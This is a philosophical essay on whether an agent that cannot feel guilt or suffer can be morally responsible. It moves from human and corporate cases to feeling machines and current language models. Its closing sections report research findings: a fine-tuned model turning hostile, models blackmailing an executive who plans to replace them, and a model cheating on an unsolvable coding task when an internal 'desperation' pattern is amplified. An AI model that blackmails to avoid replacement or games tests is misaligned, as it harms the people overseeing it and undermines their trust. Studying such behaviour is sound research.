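Suppose Owen behaves badly for once. He has promised the man next door a quiet Thursday, but he drills anyway because he wants his shelves finished. The man bangs on his door and shouts at him. Owen listens, agrees that it was wrong and says he won't do it again. He doesn't blush or stammer, and he sleeps well that night. The man goes home feeling that his anger meant nothing to Owen.

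On one view of responsibility, he might as well have. A moral agent has to answer to other people for what it does, and perhaps nobody can do that without being able to feel guilty. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be open to blame when it does wrong.
2. Blame calls on the wrongdoer to feel guilty, and guilt hurts.
3. A being that cannot suffer cannot feel guilty.
4. So a being that cannot suffer is not open to blame, and is not a moral agent.

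This would count against Owen even if Semler is right that Owen can understand why pain is bad, because it concerns how Owen responds after hurting someone.

### Resentment and kinds of responsibility

Modern discussions of blame usually start from P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observed that when someone treads on our hand, it may hurt as much if he did it by accident as if he did it out of contempt, but we resent only the contempt. We resent people's ill will or indifference, just as we are grateful for their goodwill. Strawson thought that holding people responsible largely consists of being prone to such attitudes towards them.

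Sometimes we drop our resentment because we learn that the person hurt us by accident, but we still regard him as responsible in general. With a toddler, or someone in a psychotic episode, we don't expect the usual goodwill at all. We take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and manage or treat the person instead of quarrelling with him.

Owen weighed the man's rest against his shelves and chose the shelves, which looks like the kind of indifference people resent. But the resentment is the man's, and so far nothing requires Owen to feel anything. Strawson treated guilt as the demand for goodwill turned on ourselves, and he said that resentment and guilt are connected in human beings. That connection might not hold for someone like Owen.

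In *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* (2017), the philosopher Andreas Carlsson argues that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty, and that guilt involves suffering. If Carlsson is right, the man can be furious with Owen, but Owen isn't blameworthy, because he can't deserve a feeling he can't have.

Whether this stops Owen from being a moral agent depends on what we mean by responsibility. Gary Watson argued in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) that the word covers two things. An action is attributable to someone if it shows what he values and how he has chosen to live. He is accountable for it if other people are entitled to demand better of him and to penalize him when he falls short. For instance, we can think a colleague cowardly for never speaking up in meetings without thinking he owes us an apology.

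David Shoemaker later divided responsibility into three kinds. On his account, a person is also answerable for an action if we can sensibly ask why he did it and he can give the reasons he thought justified it. To be accountable, he must also be able to take other people's interests and feelings seriously. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths may lack this ability, so a psychopath could be cruel and able to explain himself without being a fair target for resentment.

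Owen is plainly answerable in Shoemaker's sense, because he can say that he wanted the shelves up and thought one more hour wouldn't matter. It is less clear that the drilling is attributable to him, because Shoemaker connects character with caring, and Véliz quotes him as saying that a being unable to feel would be unable to care. The case for attributing it to Owen is stronger on Watson's version, which relies on a person's values. So the argument about guilt is about accountability, and an agent that was not accountable could still have acted for good or bad reasons of its own.

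### Whether blame has to hurt

Blame often has practical aims. The man wants Owen to admit what he did, make up for it if he can, and not do it again. Owen can do all of this, and many people who feel terribly guilty do less. He can offer to do the man's shopping on Friday, work out that he broke his promise because he had left the shelves until the last minute, and lend his drill to Ruth until the weekend.

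Guilt seems to help people change. June Tangney and her colleagues questioned 476 inmates of an American jail and followed up many of them after their release. In results published in 2014, inmates more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year. Those prone to shame, which is also painful, did no better overall, and some of them blamed others and then reoffended more. But the questions about guilt were partly about wanting to put things right, and this desire, rather than the pain of guilt, may be why the guilt-prone inmates did better.

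A wrongdoer's remorse also gives the victim some evidence that the wrongdoer means what he says. Owen can't provide that evidence, so his neighbour must wait to see whether next Thursday is quiet. This is a disadvantage, but people face much the same one with anyone who hides his feelings well.

Owen can't feel as bad as the man did, even if the man wants him to. Someone who thinks justice requires wrongdoers to suffer will conclude that justice can't be done in Owen's case. But it would be odd to infer that Owen did nothing to deserve blame. Imagine a burglar who takes a pill that permanently removes his capacity for guilt and then robs a house. Nobody would accept the pill as a defence. Carlsson's supporters could reply that the burglar is to blame for taking the pill, whereas Owen never chose to be as he is. They would still have to say that the burglar is less to blame for the robbery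 itself, which is hard to believe.

Véliz thinks punishing a robot would be "mere staging". We could lock it in a cell, but only a being that values its freedom can be punished by losing it. She seems right about a robot vacuum cleaner. But Owen wants his shelves, and if the landlord bans him from drilling for a month, he loses something he wants. Véliz would answer that he can't really value the shelves because he can't feel. Her point about punishment then depends on her earlier claim about valuing, so it isn't a separate reason to exclude him.

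### Companies

We already blame and punish some things that have no feelings of their own, such as companies. The lawyer Lord Thurlow is said to have asked how anyone could expect a company to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", but courts still fine companies and customers still resent them.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this isn't just a figure of speech, because a group can hold views that differ from those of most of its members. Suppose that a firm's policy is to recall a drill if it is dangerous and a recall would reach the people at risk. Its three directors vote like this:

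| | Is it dangerous? | Would a recall reach people? | Should we recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent, even though each director's own views are consistent. To act on reasons it can defend in public, the firm may have to settle the two factual questions by majority and then recall the drill, although two of its three directors oppose the recall. List and Pettit think such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the choice and get evidence about it, and has enough control to act on its judgement. They do not include guilt among these conditions.

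Pettit illustrates why this matters with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no court convicted anyone of manslaughter. If we could blame only individuals, and each had made only a small mistake, we could blame no one for much of what went wrong.

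Semler mentions the obvious reply that companies have conscious members. A company's directors can read letters from the bereaved and feel guilty, and perhaps a company without any such people would be no more responsible than a weather system. This reply is strong. The example of companies makes it plausible that an agent can be responsible without any guilt beyond that of its members, but it leaves open whether there could be responsibility if nobody felt guilt.

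### Who should pay

Véliz is more concerned that people might hide behind a machine. She describes how some American for-profit colleges use algorithms to find customers in poor areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. If we blame the algorithm for the worthless diplomas and the debts, the people who commissioned and built it escape blame, and others will take less care with the next one.

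Companies have tried to shift blame onto artificial agents. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. It suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

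The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a chatbot could ever act for moral reasons. Who should pay is often a separate question from who acted for reasons. Dog owners pay for harm done by their dogs, and employers pay for harm done by employees, who are certainly moral agents. Blaming one party also doesn't clear the others. A gangster who orders a murder is no less guilty because the gunman is guilty too. Véliz gives a good reason not to let companies treat their software as a scapegoat, but that reason would be just as good if the software were a moral agent.

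### Machines with something to lose

Someone who accepts that moral agents must be able to suffer can conclude that machines will never be moral agents. A group of scientists around Antonio Damasio, the neurologist who described Elliot, has concluded nearly the opposite, that we should give machines something like feelings.

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose using soft materials and sensors to build robots that have to maintain themselves. They base this on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature and energy within safe limits. A machine that could come to harm might care what it did, because some outcomes would be bad for it. They speak of "equivalents" to feeling, and don't claim to know that such a machine would be conscious.

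Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) extend this to other people's welfare. They argue that researchers have focused on machines that recognise emotions and display suitable ones, as psychopaths do. They think only a vulnerable and fully empathic AI would be safe. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, quotes Damasio's version, in which a machine must plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

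Existing machines are a long way from this. Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, distinguishes pain from nociception, which is the detection of damage and the reflexes this triggers. She describes a robot arm that produces "pain" signals when it collides with something. The arm adapts its movements to the signals, and in the strongest case it backs away from the object. This reflex is useful, but Sharkey sees no reason to think the arm feels pain.

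Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the idea in simulations based on experiments with capuchin monkeys. In the simplest one, each of two agents has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and only food restores it. One agent, the Possessor, can either eat the food or pass it to its Partner, which can do nothing for itself. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

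The researchers trained the Possessor by rewarding it whenever its "drive" fell. Drive is a number that goes up when the agent's energy is low. When only its own energy counted, the Possessor hardly ever passed food, and letting it observe the Partner's energy didn't help. The researchers then changed the formula to

drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

so that the Partner's hunger counted half as much as its own. Now the Possessor shared, and both agents lasted far longer. If it couldn't observe the Partner's energy, it passed food constantly to be on the safe side. If it could, it passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry.

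Yoshida and Man call the added term affective empathy, and conclude that an agent helps only when its partner's distress affects its own well-being. The result is real, but "affective empathy" is too strong a name, because a programmer who wanted an agent to value its partner's welfare without any feelings could write the same formula. The experiment shows that knowing about another's need doesn't lead an agent to help unless its objective gives that need some weight. Hume would have expected that, and so would anyone who thinks Owen helps because he values the man's welfare. The researchers didn't compare an agent that had a principled value with one whose sense of its own hunger was dulled or sharpened.

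The simulated Possessor also couldn't cut the link between the Partner's hunger and its own drive, unlike Brand's patient Charles, who disconnected the wire under his arm. A cleverer agent might find that the easiest way to relieve its distress was to stop reading its partner's signals.

### Metzinger's objection

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He wants to keep people from building machines that suffer. We have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so we can't calculate the risk, and the damage could be enormous. Conscious machines might one day outnumber humans, and a few million people alive today would have decided what their lives were like.

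Metzinger thinks a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that are bad for it, and can't step back from those states and see them as mere representations. On this view, a machine that lacked any one of these features couldn't suffer. This suggests a way to build conscious machines that can't suffer, and Metzinger discusses a proposal by Agarwal and Edelman for a system that would identify only with awareness itself and not with its frustrated preferences. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of this research, compares the result to states that Buddhists seek in meditation.

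Metzinger also argues that companies might be tempted to create artificial suffering if it motivated a system reliably, worked across many kinds of task and couldn't be switched off by the system itself. Brand came to much the same conclusion about useful pain, but he was trying to save his patients' fingers. A company that built such a system would be creating a being that could be hurt and making sure that it couldn't escape the pain.

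*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument, as he formulates it, rests on a category error about machines. If conscious machines are impossible, a ban on creating them would protect nobody. But Metzinger claims only that we don't know whether they are possible, and that it is unwise to take the risk without knowing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a practical conclusion similar to Metzinger's, but for a different reason. According to Sharkey, she thinks that robots should be replaceable tools and sees no reason to make one suffer, even to let it report damage.

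These writers disagree partly about what would keep a machine's conduct harmless. Damasio's group assumes that a machine with nothing at stake will only pretend to care, and will stop when that becomes convenient. It also assumes that a machine with something at stake will extend its concern to others. The comparison with psychopaths doesn't support this second assumption very well, because psychopaths harm people even though they can be injured or die and, as Crable notes, at least fear what may happen to them.

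Metzinger allows that suffering could lead a machine to empathy and then to morality, but this doesn't reassure him. A machine that had come to respect itself as a moral agent might notice how we had treated it, decide that it owed us nothing, and make its own survival a duty. He also says that consciousness doesn't currently seem necessary for an artificial moral agent. If he is right, we would be risking a great deal of suffering to make machines moral when we might be able to do so without it. But that assumes a machine's values could be reliable without feelings to support them, which nobody has shown. Bryson's position depends least on this assumption, since she would rely on the people in charge of the machine.

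### What current systems are like

Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, mostly try to make them behave well by training them towards certain values. In January 2026 the company Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, describing the character it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic says it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, and it keeps absolute rules for a few extreme cases, such as help with biological weapons. One reason it gives is that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even to people it doesn't suit, might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. This reason is relevant to the case of Dora, who stops drilling because of a rule she has never questioned.

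According to the document, Anthropic also wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, but without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation. This is close to how Owen behaved on his doorstep. But the document describes what Anthropic hopes for, and we need other evidence to find out whether training produces it.

In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues reported that they had further trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, it gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model's behaviour changed little. The flawed code alone therefore hadn't caused the change, and the examples had apparently taught the model something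 more general about how to treat people. This suggests that values matter a good deal to how such systems behave, and that a little training can undo them.

Having something to lose doesn't obviously make these systems safer. In another 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers tested sixteen models from several developers in fictional office scenarios. In one, a model working as an email assistant learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The scenario was contrived, the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, and nobody has shown that they minded being replaced. Still, the study doesn't support the hope that a model with something to lose will be kinder to others.

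Researchers have also looked for emotion-like states inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), an Anthropic team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each emotion. The pattern for desperation grew stronger when the model kept failing at a programming task that it couldn't complete honestly. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model was more likely to cheat, and to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Strengthening the pattern for calm made both less likely. Sometimes the model cheated even though its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion.

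This could partly support the view of Damasio's group, because it suggests that even systems without bodies have something that serves some of the functions of emotion. If so, it may be wrong to describe them as running on values alone. But the state that caused the harm resembled suffering. The researchers also say their results don't show that the model feels anything, since a pattern can influence behaviour as desperation does without anyone being desperate.

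Whether any current model is conscious remains an open question. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness. For today's language models, the result ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on their assumptions. This range shows how much the result depends on whether consciousness is a matter of, say, computation or of having a living body, and they warn that it isn't an estimate of the probability that these models are conscious. Even a conscious language model might not mind anything, in which case it couldn't suffer or feel guilty.

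What a model says about its feelings doesn't settle whether it has them. It learned from human writing, in which people often say that they are sorry or that they care, and its developers then trained it in how to talk about itself. Anthropic says in its constitution that, for reasons like these, it doesn't treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence. The same caution applies when a model says it feels nothing.

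Other researchers ask what a responsible machine would need apart from feeling. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that neither requires sentience, but that current systems have neither and won't develop them by accident. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) says that a machine with an ethics of its own would have to work out its principles, intend to follow them and revise them when they conflict. Lu thinks that today's language models can't do this, and leaves open whether full moral responsibility would also require consciousness.

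Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that these capacities have to persist over time, and this is where many chatbots differ most from Owen. A chatbot that gives a grieving customer the wrong refund policy may apologise more gracefully than Owen could. But unless it has lasting memory, it will have no record of her in its next conversation, and it can't keep a promise to do better. If the next customer gets the right answer, it will usually be because someone at the company has corrected the chatbot.
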